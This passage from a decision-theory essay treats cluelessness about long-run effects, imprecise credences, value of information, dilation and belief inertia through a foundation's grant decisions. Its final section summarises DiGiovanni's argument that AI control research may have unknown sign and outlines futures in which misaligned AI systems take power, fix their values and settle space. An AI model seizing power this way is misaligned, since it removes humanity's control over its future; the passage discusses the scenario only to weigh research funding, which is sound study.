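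Lewis also thinks that imprecise credences describe his uncertainty badly. Under maximality, a single dissenting function in the representor is enough to make two options incomparable, even if every other function ranks them the same way. That would be reasonable if he had no idea which functions were more plausible, but he thinks people usually do have some idea. He might consider both 5% and 70% as the chance of rain tomorrow and still find one of them more sensible. If he gave the 5% four times as much weight, he would arrive at 18%. A defender of imprecise credences will reply that the weights are as arbitrary as the probability they produce. Lewis's answer is that the representor is arbitrary too, because nobody can tell by introspection exactly which functions belong in it, and maximality is far more sensitive to one odd member than an average is. (He adds that some imprecise credences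 would never narrow, however much evidence came in.)

Lewis's account has trouble with questions that are complex by Greaves's definition but that no amount of work will settle. A commenter on his post gives the example of which beings are conscious, a question on which considerable uncertainty might remain after millions of years of effort. There are serious reasons on each side, so the cluelessness is complex, but the credences aren't fragile. Lewis replies that he would still settle on a precise number, which need not be ½, and act on it. This is consistent, but it implies that complex cluelessness can occur without fragile credences. His proposal therefore works better as advice about which questions deserve more thought than as a definition of complex cluelessness.

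### What a study is worth

A funder with precise credences can use a standard method to calculate the value of thinking longer. The clinics from the first example had a visible benefit of 1 and a long-run effect of +9 or −9, so their total value is either +10 or −8. At even odds, funding them now has an expected value of 1 and refusing has a value of 0, so a foundation that has to decide today should fund them.

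Suppose the foundation can first commission a free study that reports whether the total effect is good or bad, and that the report is correct with probability *a* in either case. Because the odds were even, the two reports are equally likely. After a favourable report, the foundation's credence that the clinics are good is *a*, so by the earlier formula funding them is worth 18*a* − 8. After an unfavourable report, its credence is 1 − *a*, and funding them is worth 10 − 18*a*. The foundation funds the clinics if their value given the report is above 0.

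| Accuracy of the study | Funding after a favourable report | Funding after an unfavourable report | Value of choosing after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | +1.36 | +0.64 | 1 |
| 60% | +2.80 | −0.80 | 1.4 |
| 80% | +6.40 | −4.40 | 3.2 |
| 100% | +10 | −8 | 5 |

With the 80% study, the foundation funds the clinics half the time, with an expected value of +6.4, and refuses them half the time, with a value of 0. The average is 3.2, compared with 1 without the study, so the value of information is 2.2. With the 52% study, the clinics are still worth funding after bad news, so no result would change the choice. The expected values after good and bad news average 1, the same as without the study. A study with accuracy *a* has some value only if the expected value of funding after an unfavourable report, 10 − 18*a*, is negative, which requires an accuracy above 5/9, or about 56%.

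The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. The expected value of each option today is the average of what its expected value will be after each possible result *r*, weighted by the probability of that result. Someone who ignored the study would choose a single option *x* for all results, while someone who reads it can choose the best option for each, so

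max over *x* of Σ P(*r*) EV(*x* | *r*) ≤ Σ P(*r*) × max over *x* of EV(*x* | *r*).

The two sides are equal when the same option is best after every possible result. The proof assumes that the agent has precise credences, updates them in the usual Bayesian way and will then choose the option with the highest expected value. The guarantee can fail for imprecise credences, because these sometimes widen whatever the evidence turns out to be.

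Even an extremely fragile credence may therefore give no reason to wait. If the clinics were worth either +10 or +1, a week's reading might move the foundation's credence in the better outcome from 0.5 to 0.99 or to 0.01, but the foundation would fund them in either case. Fragility justifies delay only if a finding that would reverse the decision is reasonably likely, and how likely it must be depends on how large a loss the reversal would prevent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering that the clinics are certainly worth −8 adds only 0.008 to the value of looking.

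Lewis uses a similar example when he answers commenters. Suppose that a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has a known benefit of 1, and that its effect on armed conflict has an expected value of 0 but a standard deviation of 10. Lewis says an hour's thought is worthwhile if it would move the donor's estimate of that effect by 2 units on average, but that the donor should go with his current best guess if even a decade of thought would leave the estimate unchanged. If the shift follows a bell curve, the hour raises the expected value of the donor's choice from 1 to about 1.58, because there is roughly one chance in three that the estimated total will turn negative and he will keep his money. An hour that moved the estimate by only 0.2 on average would add about two millionths of a unit, roughly 300,000 times less, because the donor would almost never change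 his mind.

A weak study can still be a useful part of a larger inquiry. The foundation gains nothing from one study that is right 52% of the time, but three independent ones could all be unfavourable, which would lower its credence in a good outcome to 0.44, just below the break-even point of 4/9. Together, the three are worth about 0.009. That is hardly worth paying for, but it is more than the studies are worth separately, and someone who assessed them one at a time would never commission the first. Funders also make many decisions over the years. Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulates a funder that repeatedly chooses among charitable programmes, and finds that total welfare differs substantially between simple policies, such as relying on a single study, and policies that optimise when to evaluate again.

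### When to stop pondering

Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also describes cluelessness without imprecise credences, but he departs further from the Bayesian picture. He uses the term for having no idea what to do, which he distinguishes from facing acts whose possible values merely span a wide range. In a passage that Lewis quotes, he advises people to ponder until it no longer feels right to ponder, and then to choose whichever act feels most right. He knows this sounds empty and adds a more concrete rule. If pondering has a downside, people should ponder only if they expect to separate the better options from the worse ones soon enough to justify it, and otherwise choose at once.

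Trammell thinks the early stages of pondering may achieve nothing. When someone chooses between two options by estimating the expected utility of each, Trammell predicts that for some length of time, perhaps a few thousandths of a second and perhaps thousands of years, the estimates do no better than random choice. A Bayesian would expect even one second of thought to do slightly better than chance. On Trammell's view, a donor who stops too early has spent time thinking and still chosen at random.

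An inquiry that stops too early can also be a waste for a funder with precise credences, as the 52% study was in the clinics example. But that funder has a reason to fund the clinics all along, because they are worth 1 on its present credences, whereas Trammell's donor has no such reason until the pondering succeeds. Which of them better represents a real donor depends on whether quick guesses about long-run effects are worth anything, and Lewis believes there is evidence about this.

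### Do forecasters show that guesses are worth something?

Lewis uses political forecasts as his example because nobody can check a guess about the year 3000. In December 2017, the forecasting site Good Judgement Open asked whether any European Union country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew very little about the politics of the other 27 members, and he guessed 10% mostly because such referendums are rare. No country scheduled one. His Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared error (lower is better), was 0.02, and the median forecaster's was 0.019. Across all his questions, Lewis averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32. He considers both averages much better than chance.

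A commenter objects that always answering 50% scores 0.25, which would put Lewis barely ahead of that strategy and the median forecaster behind it. That figure is right for the version of the Brier score that squares the error on "yes" alone, but Lewis appears to use the version that adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no". He reports 0.02 for a 10% forecast of an event that doesn't happen, which matches the second version (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02) and not the first (0.1² = 0.01). On the second version, a constant 50% scores 0.5. Lewis's average and the median forecaster's are both well below that, so his claim stands.

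Still, it takes little skill to do better than answering 50% to every question. If one in ten of the events on a list happens, answering 10% to every question scores 0.18 without any thought about the events. No such base rates exist for the long-run effects of bed nets. Lewis answers that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates. In early 2019, someone asking whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could start from the usual staff turnover. But if newspapers then reported that his job was at risk, the forecaster had no statistic for deciding whether to move from 10% to 11% or to 67%. Forecasters make such judgements quickly (one of the best told Lewis that a first forecast takes about an hour), and they still beat chance. Lewis infers that guesses about long-run effects are probably better than nothing too, and that Trammell's period of useless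 pondering is usually short.

Anthony DiGiovanni, whose posts argue that impartial altruists are clueless about every choice they face, rejects this inference. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), he grants that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence for such guesses, but argues that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about *total* consequences tend to be right. These intuitions may instead reflect something else, such as which possibilities people happen to think of. Political forecasters deal with variations on familiar mechanisms, while the distant future may depend on very different ones. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to weigh the forecasting record against these worries, and thinks an intuition about how to weigh them would itself need weighing.

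Bias seems to be the most serious of these worries. Lewis can accept a very noisy guess, since one that is right 50.1% of the time still beats a coin flip, but a biased guess may be right less than half the time. If donors notice the good side effects of charities they already like more readily than the bad ones, their guesses about those charities could be worse than a coin flip. A good record of forecasting elections would not reveal this, because forecasters find out who won and can correct themselves.

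Lewis also argues that people who settle on precise credences make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, because you can't say that one procedure does better on average without deciding how much each kind of decision counts. He regards that as assuming a precise probability distribution. His reply is less convincing where people can count the results, as they can with forecasts.

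dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tries to get past this exchange with a simulation. It compares a precise Bayesian with two agents that have imprecise credences, one of which keeps to the status quo when options are incomparable while the other picks freely among them. Where the agents receive feedback, the free picker does as well as the Bayesian. The agent that keeps to the status quo does not act once in 300 runs. Its credences are too wide for it to act, and they stay wide because it never acts. In single decisions without feedback, *The Learning Trap* reports that precise best guesses do exactly as well as coin flips. That supports DiGiovanni, but only for guesses like those of the simulated agents, and he and Lewis disagree about whether real donors know more than that.

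They disagree less about whether inquiry could ever help. In his *AMA* (2026), a public question session held that July, DiGiovanni attributes cluelessness mostly to the fact that nobody has yet developed the relevant theory. He also finds it plausible that people could compare some actions if they had far more evidence and better models, though he expects both to be very hard to get. But he thinks that in the meantime impartial altruism favours no action over any other, and that this applies to doing the research too.

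### An inquiry into births and deaths

GiveWell commissioned roughly the kind of inquiry Lewis recommends. Readers sometimes asked whether charities that save lives cause overpopulation, and GiveWell hired David Roodman to review the evidence. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, Roodman (2014) reviews five kinds of study, from historical records to surveys of individual families, and asks how many births parents forgo for each child's life a programme saves.

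The raw figures suggest that parents forgo many births when fewer of their children die. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, lifetime births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, and the number of children each woman lost before they reached 15 fell from 1.8 to about 0.2. That is roughly two fewer births for each death avoided. A comparison between countries in 1990 gives a ratio of four to one. Roodman doubts that such figures measure the effect of saving a life, since it is hard to believe that a family would have four extra children because it lost one. Causation also runs the other way, because a woman who has fewer children has fewer who can die. Schooling and income may also reduce both births and deaths.

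Roodman concludes that saving a life rarely averts more than one birth. Where women have been converging on two children or fewer, couples aim for a certain family size, so saving a child leads them to have almost exactly one fewer birth, and the population hardly changes. In the few countries where couples don't appear to limit their families much, such as Niger and Mali, the effect is mainly biological, because a mother whose baby survives goes on breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy. Roodman finds a reduction of a half or a third of a birth more plausible there, so each life saved adds between half and two-thirds of a person in the short term.

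A donor who had accepted the Gates Foundation's claim that saving children's lives slows population growth held a fragile credence, because one researcher's review should have made her much less confident. But the review doesn't seem to have changed any grant. In *David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, GiveWell called the question only a moderate priority because it had "limited relevance to which charities we recommend and how we rank them". GiveWell accepted that saving lives probably speeds up population growth somewhat where contraception is hard to get and nothing else improves, but the post announced no change in its recommendations. The Against Malaria Foundation was not a top charity at the time, though it had been one before and became one again.

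Some arithmetic shows how a good answer to this question can leave the decision as it was. Suppose that the long-run effect of the clinics comes entirely through population. It is +9 if the population changes for the better and −9 if it changes for the worse. Let *q* be the credence that the clinics increase the population and *g* the credence that a larger population is better, and let the two questions be independent. The credence in a good outcome is then

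*c* = *qg* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*).

If *g* is ½, then *c* is ½ whatever *q* is, so even a perfect answer to Roodman's question can't affect the decision. Suppose his review raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9. If the foundation's *g* is 0.6, the clinics' expected value rises from +1 to +2.44, and it still funds them. If its *g* is 0.4, their expected value falls from +1 to −0.44, and it no longer does. How the foundation should respond to the review therefore depends on *g*, which the review was not meant to estimate.

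That second question came up in the comments on GiveWell's post. One reader thought faster population growth in high-fertility countries would lower living standards. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, expected many communities to gain from larger populations, partly because successful emigrants send money home. They discussed it for several weeks without agreeing.

Where each life saved is offset by close to one fewer birth, the remaining effect on population can be ignored for most purposes. But on Bostrom's figures, even an undetectable change in the risk of extinction could outweigh the lives saved, and no review of fertility studies could show that the remaining effect is too small to cause such a change.

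### A donor who learned the answer

Another commenter on Lewis's post thinks such inquiries are a poor use of time, even when they succeed. Suppose the donor finishes her research and concludes that bed nets promote economic growth, that growth in poor countries is among the best ways to improve the distant future, and that this matters far more than the deaths the nets prevent. The commenter says she still shouldn't donate to the bed net charity. She should look for whichever charity produces the most growth per dollar, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were one she had chosen for preventing malaria. The commenter compares her to an opera lover who says that giving to the opera is the best way to improve human welfare.

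Lewis largely agrees. He thinks donations to the malaria charity do more good than harm, but that the charity is very unlikely to be the best choice for someone whose main concern is the distant future. He says he used it only as a toy example. He also thinks people often don't notice that their reason for supporting something has changed. For example, some animal advocates concede that giving up meat might not reduce animal suffering overall, once they count the wild animals that farmland displaces, and say the real aim is to change attitudes. But they seldom ask whether promoting a vegan diet is the best way to do that.

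The objection does not make information worthless. A finding can change a decision by pointing to a third option. Suppose the long-run effect of the clinics depends on whether growth is good, and the foundation could instead fund a trade programme with no near-term benefit but five times the effect on growth. The programme is then worth +45 or −45. At even odds, the programme has an expected value of 0 and the clinics 1, so a foundation that must decide today funds the clinics. After a favourable report from the 80% study, the programme is worth +27 and the clinics +6.4. After an unfavourable report, both are negative and the foundation keeps its money. Adding the programme raises the value of choosing after the study from 3.2 to 13.5, but the clinics, which were the best choice before the study, don't get the grant whatever it finds.

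## A free study that a funder might refuse

Good's theorem, that free information never has negative value, doesn't cover a foundation with imprecise credences, and a review like Roodman's can show why. Suppose the trustees can't choose between 0.4 and 0.6 as their credence *g* that a larger population is better, so their representor contains one function with each value. Before the review, they think the clinics are as likely to lower the population as to raise it, so the clinics are worth +1 on both functions and the foundation is ready to pay for them. If the review raises *q*, the credence that the clinics increase the population, to 0.9, the clinics are worth +2.44 on one function and −0.44 on the other. If it lowers *q* to 0.1, the two values are swapped. Either result makes the clinics worth funding on one function but not on the other.

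This is *dilation*, the widening of an imprecise credence whatever the new evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman were the first to study it systematically, in 1993. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) is one of several works showing that dilation can lead people to pay to avoid free evidence.

### A coin and a report

In a simpler case, a grant pays +3 if a fair coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, so its expected value is 1, while refusing is worth 0. G is a proposition unrelated to the coin, and the funder knows so little about it that its probability *g* may be anything from 0 to 1. Someone has tossed the coin and offers the funder a free report that shows only whether the coin and G match. They match if the coin landed heads and G is true, or if it landed tails and G is false.

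A match can come about through heads and a true G, with probability ½*g*, or through tails and a false G, with probability ½(1 − *g*). These add up to ½ whatever *g* is. Therefore

P(heads | match) = ½*g* ÷ ½ = *g*

P(heads | no match) = ½(1 − *g*) ÷ ½ = 1 − *g*.

The grant is worth 3*g* − (1 − *g*) = 4*g* − 1 after a match and 3 − 4*g* after no match:

| *g* | Grant after a match | Grant after no match | Average of the two | Value of choosing after the report, for a funder sure of this *g* |
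|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +3 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 |

Before the report, the grant is worth 1 on every function. After it, whichever result it gives, the grant's value ranges from −1 to 3 across the functions. A funder that follows the worst-case rule would make the grant before seeing the report but refuse it afterwards. Since the funder can foresee this, it compares a grant worth 1 with a refusal worth 0, and it would give up anything worth less than 1 to avoid seeing the report.

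Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, get the same numbers from an example with marbles. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 on black and loses 1 on white. The chance of black is exactly ½ until the bettor learns which urn the coin selected, and then it could be anything from 0 to 1. They call evidence "free" if it changes neither the options nor the value of the outcomes. Someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* has a good reason not to find out who did it, but that evidence isn't free, because knowing would spoil the book.

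The loss can be large. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an agent that has to predict a yes-or-no event whose probability it knows. The agent then observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown, and its credence spreads out to cover everything from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the agent now guesses at random. If the event's known probability was 95%, using the observation lowers the agent's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

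### Why the trustees would pay not to know

In the two middle columns of the coin table, making the grant after a match is bad if *g* is low, and making it after no match is bad if *g* is high. A funder that makes the grant without reading the report holds both bets, and they hedge each other, as Elga's two bets on H did. Reading the report separates the bets, so under the worst-case rule the funder judges the first as if *g* were 0 and the second as if *g* were 1, even though *g* can't be both.

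*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), also by Grünwald and Halpern, describes this as a difference between two games against a hostile bookie. If the bookie has to fix *g* before anyone sees the report, making the grant every time is worth 1, whatever he chooses. If he can choose after seeing the report, he will set *g* at 0 after a match and at 1 after no match, and a funder that makes the grant loses 1 each time. Refusing, as the worst-case rule requires, is right in the second game. But whether larger populations are good for the world doesn't depend on what Roodman found, so the first game, in which the funder should ignore the report, seems a much better model of a foundation's position.

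Dilation also requires that the representor leave open whether the two events are connected, as Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed. Here, a match is evidence for heads if *g* is above ½, against heads if *g* is below ½, and irrelevant if *g* is exactly ½. The funder has no idea which is true, so it can neither treat the report as irrelevant nor tell what to conclude from it.

The trustees would refuse the free study even though Good's theorem supports reading it under each function separately. The last column of the table never falls below 1, so a committee member who could decide alone after the report would be happy to read it. But Bradley and Steele explain that no member can decide alone. The member with *g* = 1 wants to make the grant only after a match, and the member with *g* = 0 only after no match. Both know that the committee settles disagreements by the worst-case rule and will refuse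 the grant in either case, so both value reading the report at 0. They agree that the committee shouldn't read it because each fears how the other would affect the committee's decision.

### Signing before reading

Bradley and Steele compare this reasoning to that of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens. A foundation can protect itself more easily by signing the grant agreement before it reads the report.

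If the funder can bind itself like this, it is choosing among four plans. Making the grant whatever the report reveals is worth 1 on every function, and never making it is worth 0. Making it only after a match is worth ½(4*g* − 1), which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and making it only after no match has the same range. Under the worst-case rule the funder picks the first plan, so the report is worth 0 and the funder has no reason to pay to avoid it. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of information this way, as the gain from being able to choose a policy that responds to what one learns. On that definition, free information can't do harm as long as ignoring it is one of the available policies.

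Without a contract, the grant depends on whether the trustees stick to the plan. Under the worst-case rule, they prefer to refuse once they have read the report, so making the grant would mean acting against that preference out of loyalty to a decision they no longer agree with. Under maximality, making the grant and refusing it are both permissible after the report, so they can follow the earlier plan, just as Sally could let her refusal of Elga's first bet settle what to do about the second. Under the status quo rule, the trustees won't make the grant once they have read the report, unless a standing commitment makes paying the default.

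Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality it is always permissible to take free evidence. For any function in the representor, maximality permits the option that the function ranks highest after each result, so the funder might choose that option whatever the result. By Good's theorem, learning and then choosing this way is at least as good on that function as not learning. So no function in the representor ranks not learning above learning for every way the funder might go on to choose.

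Maximality doesn't forbid paying to stay ignorant. If the trustees can't predict what they will do after the report, the member with *g* = 1 assigns reading it a value of 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on which of the four plans they end up following. Paying a price *k* to avoid the report and then making the grant is worth 1 − *k*, so reading is certain to be better only if *k* exceeds 1.5. By this reckoning, a funder may pay 1.4 to avoid a free report, which leaves it with −0.4 in expectation, when it could have read the report, refused the grant and had 0. This seems too permissive, and the fault lies in assuming that the trustees can only guess at their own later decision. If they can rely on themselves to carry out a plan, they have no reason to pay to avoid the report.

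Bradley and Steele think that no rule for imprecise credences can do better than this. The worst-case rule violates independence, the principle that a preference between two options should survive when each becomes one half of a gamble whose other half is the same. After a match, the worst-case funder prefers refusing the grant to making it. But suppose the funder will make the grant if there is no match. Making it after a match as well gives a plan certain to be worth 1, while refusing after a match gives a plan that could be worth −0.5, so the funder now prefers making the grant. Bradley and Steele argue that anyone whose preferences reverse in this way will sometimes pay to avoid evidence. Maximality avoids the reversal by leaving some options unranked. Bradley and Steele therefore settle for a weaker principle, that avoiding free evidence should never be the *only* permissible choice.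 Their best remark against the stronger cases is that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence before paying to avoid it.

### Changing how the trustees update

The trustees could also try to prevent the dilation by changing their updating rule. So far they have updated each function separately in the ordinary Bayesian way. According to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), the same imprecise model may dilate under one rule and not under another, and the choice of rule is in effect an assumption about why some information is missing. But other rules can cause the opposite fault, *contraction*, where a credence narrows whatever one learns, and that is no easier to defend. Discarding the functions that predicted the evidence badly would not help in the coin case either, because every value of *g* gave a match the same probability of ½.

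*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead puts further probabilities on top of the set and claims, based partly on a conjecture, that the resulting first-order credences effectively don't dilate. Such weights could help. If the funder gives equal weight to values of *g* equally far above and below ½, the average chance of heads is still ½ after either result, and the grant is still worth 1. But this is close to Lewis's weighted average, and it won't satisfy anyone who adopted imprecise credences because the evidence about G supported no numbers.

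Precise credences don't completely remove the problem either. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update correctly, and Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people who are unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. This could happen with the 52% study of the clinics. An unfavourable report should leave the clinics worth +0.64, still enough to fund them. But if the trustees know that they would panic and refuse to fund them, reading the study gives them half of +1.36, or 0.68, compared with 1 for funding the clinics without reading it. These trustees are afraid of making a mistake, whereas the worst-case funder expects to update its credences and follow its rule perfectly.

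Dilation would probably seldom lead a real foundation to refuse a grant it would otherwise have made, because the foundation's credences have to agree before the study. In the example of Roodman's review, the foundation had a credence of exactly ½ that the clinics would raise the population. But neither the evidence on fertility nor the evidence on growth supports a precise credence the way knowing that a coin is fair does. Suppose the trustees' credence that the clinics would raise the population ran from 0.4 to 0.6, and they had no idea whether a larger population was better. The clinics would then be worth anything from −0.8 to +2.8 before the review. The review might widen that range further, but a funder who decides by the worst case would already have refused the grant.

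### Evidence that never narrows the range

A more serious worry for funders is *belief inertia*, in which the evidence comes in and an imprecise credence stays as wide as it was. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias and a representor that contains every prior opinion about the bias. We can describe many of these priors with two numbers, the credence *t* in heads before any tosses and the strength *s* with which the prior resists change. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is

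(*st* + *h*) ÷ (*s* + *n*).

The untossed coin from the beginning, with every bias equally likely, had *s* = 2 and *t* = ½, so eight heads in ten tosses would raise the credence from 0.5 to 0.75. With a prior of *t* = 0.1 and a strength of a million, the same tosses would raise it only to 0.100007. With an equally strong prior of *t* = 0.99, it would stay near 0.99. If the representor contains every prior, then for any record of tosses and any number between 0 and 1, it contains a function that gives that number after updating on the record. The range of credences would therefore still be 0 to 1 even after ten billion tosses.

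Bayesians usually answer worries about priors by saying that priors "wash out" as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe this defence as a pillar of Bayesian philosophy. Although enough tosses would overcome any one of these stubborn priors, no number of tosses would overcome them all, because the set always contains a more stubborn one. Stewart and Nielsen also repeat Seidenfeld's observation that the short run is often of greater interest than the limit, as it surely is for a foundation making grants this year.

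The statistician Peter Walley's remedy is to fix *s* and allow any *t*. With *s* = 2, eight heads in ten tosses give a range from 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83. The lower end comes from adding two imaginary tails to the record, and the upper end from adding two imaginary heads. The width of the range is *s* ÷ (*s* + *n*), so it shrinks from 1 before any tosses to 0.17 after ten and about 0.02 after a hundred. The tosses don't determine *s*, and with *s* = 10 the same record would give 0.4 to 0.9. A critic can fairly say that *s* is as arbitrary as a single precise credence would be, but it does less harm because the choice matters less as the number of tosses grows.

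Walley's set is the better model of how people should learn, because a funder has no reason to include a prior that would take millions of tosses to shift. It suits questions with repeated cases. If a funder looked at twelve countries where charities had opened clinics and found that the government had cut its health budget in nine, then with *s* = 2 the funder's credence that the next government would cut its budget would run from 0.64 to 0.79. That would be useful to know, although countries are less alike than tosses of one coin.

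For the sign of the clinics' total effect, *n* is 0. Nobody has observed how a grant like this one turned out a thousand years later, and no current trustee will live long enough to do so. With no tosses, Walley's range is 0 to 1, the same as for the inert set. So belief inertia's practical prediction is right on this question, though for a different reason, since the evidence that would narrow the range never arrives. The funder gets only indirect evidence, such as arguments about growth or the history of earlier population booms, and neither model specifies how many tosses a historical analogy should count as. A foundation whose credence runs from ⅓ to ⅔ must have got there by weighing arguments. Further arguments might narrow that range, but the foundation can't count on them to do so at any particular rate.

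### When research is worth commissioning

A precise foundation at even odds gains something from a free study of the clinics that is right 60% of the time, and more from one that is right 80% of the time. For an imprecise foundation with credences of ⅓ and ⅔, the two studies differ much more:

| Study and result | Clinics on the pessimistic function | Clinics on the optimistic function |
|---|---|---|
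| No study | −2 | +4 |
| 60%, favourable | −0.29 | +5.50 |
| 60%, unfavourable | −3.50 | +2.29 |
| 80%, favourable | +4 | +8 |
| 80%, unfavourable | −6 | −2 |

Whatever the 60% study finds, funding the clinics still has negative expected value on the pessimistic function and positive expected value on the optimistic one, so the study has no value on either. After the 80% study, the expected value is positive on both functions if the report is favourable and negative on both if it is not, so the foundation will fund the clinics only after a favourable report. The probability of such a report is 0.4 on the pessimistic function and 0.6 on the optimistic one, which makes commissioning the study worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on the first and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on the second. On both functions, this is better than either refusing or funding the clinics at once. Maximality did not settle whether to fund the clinics,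 but it *requires* the foundation to commission the 80% study if it is free.

If the study has a price, whether the foundation should commission it depends on the decision rule. The study is worth 1.6 more than refusing on the pessimistic function, and 0.8 more than funding straight away on the optimistic one. Iskandar recommends reporting this whole range, so that readers can see whether the case for research depends on a choice of probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. At a price of 0.5, the study is worth buying on both functions. At 1.2, it is worth buying only on the pessimistic one, so under maximality the foundation may either commission it or fund the clinics immediately. Refusing the clinics outright is not permitted, because commissioning the study is better on both functions. Under the worst-case rule, or the status quo rule with refusal as the default, the foundation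 should pay up to 1.6 for the study.

The worst-case rule can also make a funder pay too much for information. Iskandar shows that the value of information under this rule may be higher than on any probability function in the set. Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects with opposite effects, each worth +1 if it turns out well and −1 if it turns out badly. One function gives the first project a 0.9 probability of turning out well, and the other gives it 0.1. On either function, the project more likely to turn out well has an expected value of 0.8, so learning which one is good would add 0.2. But a worst-case funder would refuse both projects without that information and get 0, so it would pay up to 1 to learn it.

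A study may settle the matter with only one of its possible results. If it is right 65% of the time, a favourable report makes the clinics worth +0.67 on the pessimistic function, so both functions support funding them, while an unfavourable report leaves the functions divided. A foundation that would otherwise refuse gains from this study, because it has about an even chance of getting a result that lets it fund the clinics. A foundation that would otherwise fund them has less reason to want the study, because it may end up refusing a grant that nobody has shown to be bad.

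Even a report that dilates may be worth having if the funder will go on to learn something else. Suppose the funder in the coin example can later learn for free whether G is true. This is useless by itself, because G has nothing to do with the coin. But from G and the report together, the funder can work out how the coin landed and make the grant only on heads, which is worth 1.5. Roodman's review would need to be combined with evidence about whether a larger population is better. With *q* at 0.9, the trustees will agree to fund the clinics if the lower of their two values of *g* rises from 0.40 to just above 0.43. A favourable result from a study that was right only 55% of the time would raise it enough. But it is hard to find any study of the population question whose accuracy one could vouch for.

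The analysis so far assumes that research affects only the decision it informs. The forum comment *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes DiGiovanni's objection that research has other effects. For example, someone who spends an evening thinking about which projects are robust may notice different projects and end up attempting something worse than he would have done by default. The commenter replies that learning can go wrong in any field, and nobody concludes from this that learning is pointless. In the clinics example, the free 80% study remains the best choice on both functions unless its side effects reduce its value by more than 0.8 on the optimistic function or 1.6 on the pessimistic one. The side effects of a desk review by one researcher are probably like those in the old lady example, with no more reason to expect harm than good. The side effects of a large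 research programme that trains people and changes what a whole field works on are harder to dismiss in this way.

Before commissioning a study, the trustees should try to describe a result that would bring the most pessimistic function in their representor above the break-even point, or the most optimistic one below it, and ask how likely the study is to produce that result. They can probably do this if they are divided over Clough's worry about health budgets. If they are divided over the year 3000 and can't think of any such result, they have no reason to delay the decision for a study.

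## A grant for AI safety research whose sign is unknown

Trustees who disagree about the year 3000 may be unable to think of any study that would settle the matter. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that everyone who tries to improve the world impartially is in this position. His main example is work on AI control, one technique for preventing AI systems from taking power away from humanity. He compares this work with doing nothing and concludes that neither is better, although many effective altruists consider such work an unusually safe bet. A foundation considering a grant for it needs to know whether he is right and, if he is, whether it should refuse the grant.

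### Futures that people know only in outline

Someone betting on a horse race doesn't know which horse will win, but can list the runners and knows what each ticket would pay. DiGiovanni thinks people who care about the whole future don't know even this much. Some possible outcomes of their choices have never occurred to them, and they can describe others only in outline. He calls both problems *unawareness*.

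An outcome's value depends on details that an outline leaves out. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean that an AI with goals its makers did not intend fills all the space it can reach with paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1% of that space. DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single expected value with a set of expected values. He lists the outcomes he can think of, adds a "catch-all" for everything else, divides each outcome into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Since the evidence doesn't determine how likely the versions are, he uses a set of probability functions. One function might give the paperclip version of a takeover a probability of 0.8 and the other version 0.2, and another function might reverse them. If the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other is worth 0.5, a takeover is worth 0.1 on the first function and 0.4 on the second.

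Each action then has one expected value for each function, and DiGiovanni compares actions by the same rule as maximality. Unawareness therefore affects the decision by making the foundation's representor very wide.

It is hard to narrow the set by describing the outcomes in more detail, because ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 categories, and the value of each still depends on further details. DiGiovanni admits that the values he gives to the specific versions are arbitrary too, and defends the set only as the least bad way to represent views as vague as his.

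### The right target and a steady aim

Donors who want to reduce a catastrophic risk usually choose an outcome to prevent, study its causes and pay for work that seems likely to prevent it. Using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä, DiGiovanni argues that such work is better than nothing only if it meets two conditions.

*Outcome robustness* means that changing the target in the intended direction would be good on balance. If the work prevents the target here, a permanent takeover by AI systems, humans may go on to settle space. Whether that is better depends on who is in charge and how willing they are to rethink their values. DiGiovanni suggests that some human motives are frightening even compared with those of AI systems. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilisations might do so instead, with results that are even harder to guess.

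*Implementation robustness* means that the work would move the target in the intended direction without changing anything else enough to outweigh the benefit. Control research might make AI companies complacent, speed up AI development or attract people who would otherwise do something more useful. It might also change the race to build AI in a way that leads to a war with new weapons.

### Four futures and some wild guesses

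To see how much these worries matter, DiGiovanni builds a small model with four long-run outcomes:

- **Rogue:** AI systems that have taken power from humans fix their own values permanently and settle space.
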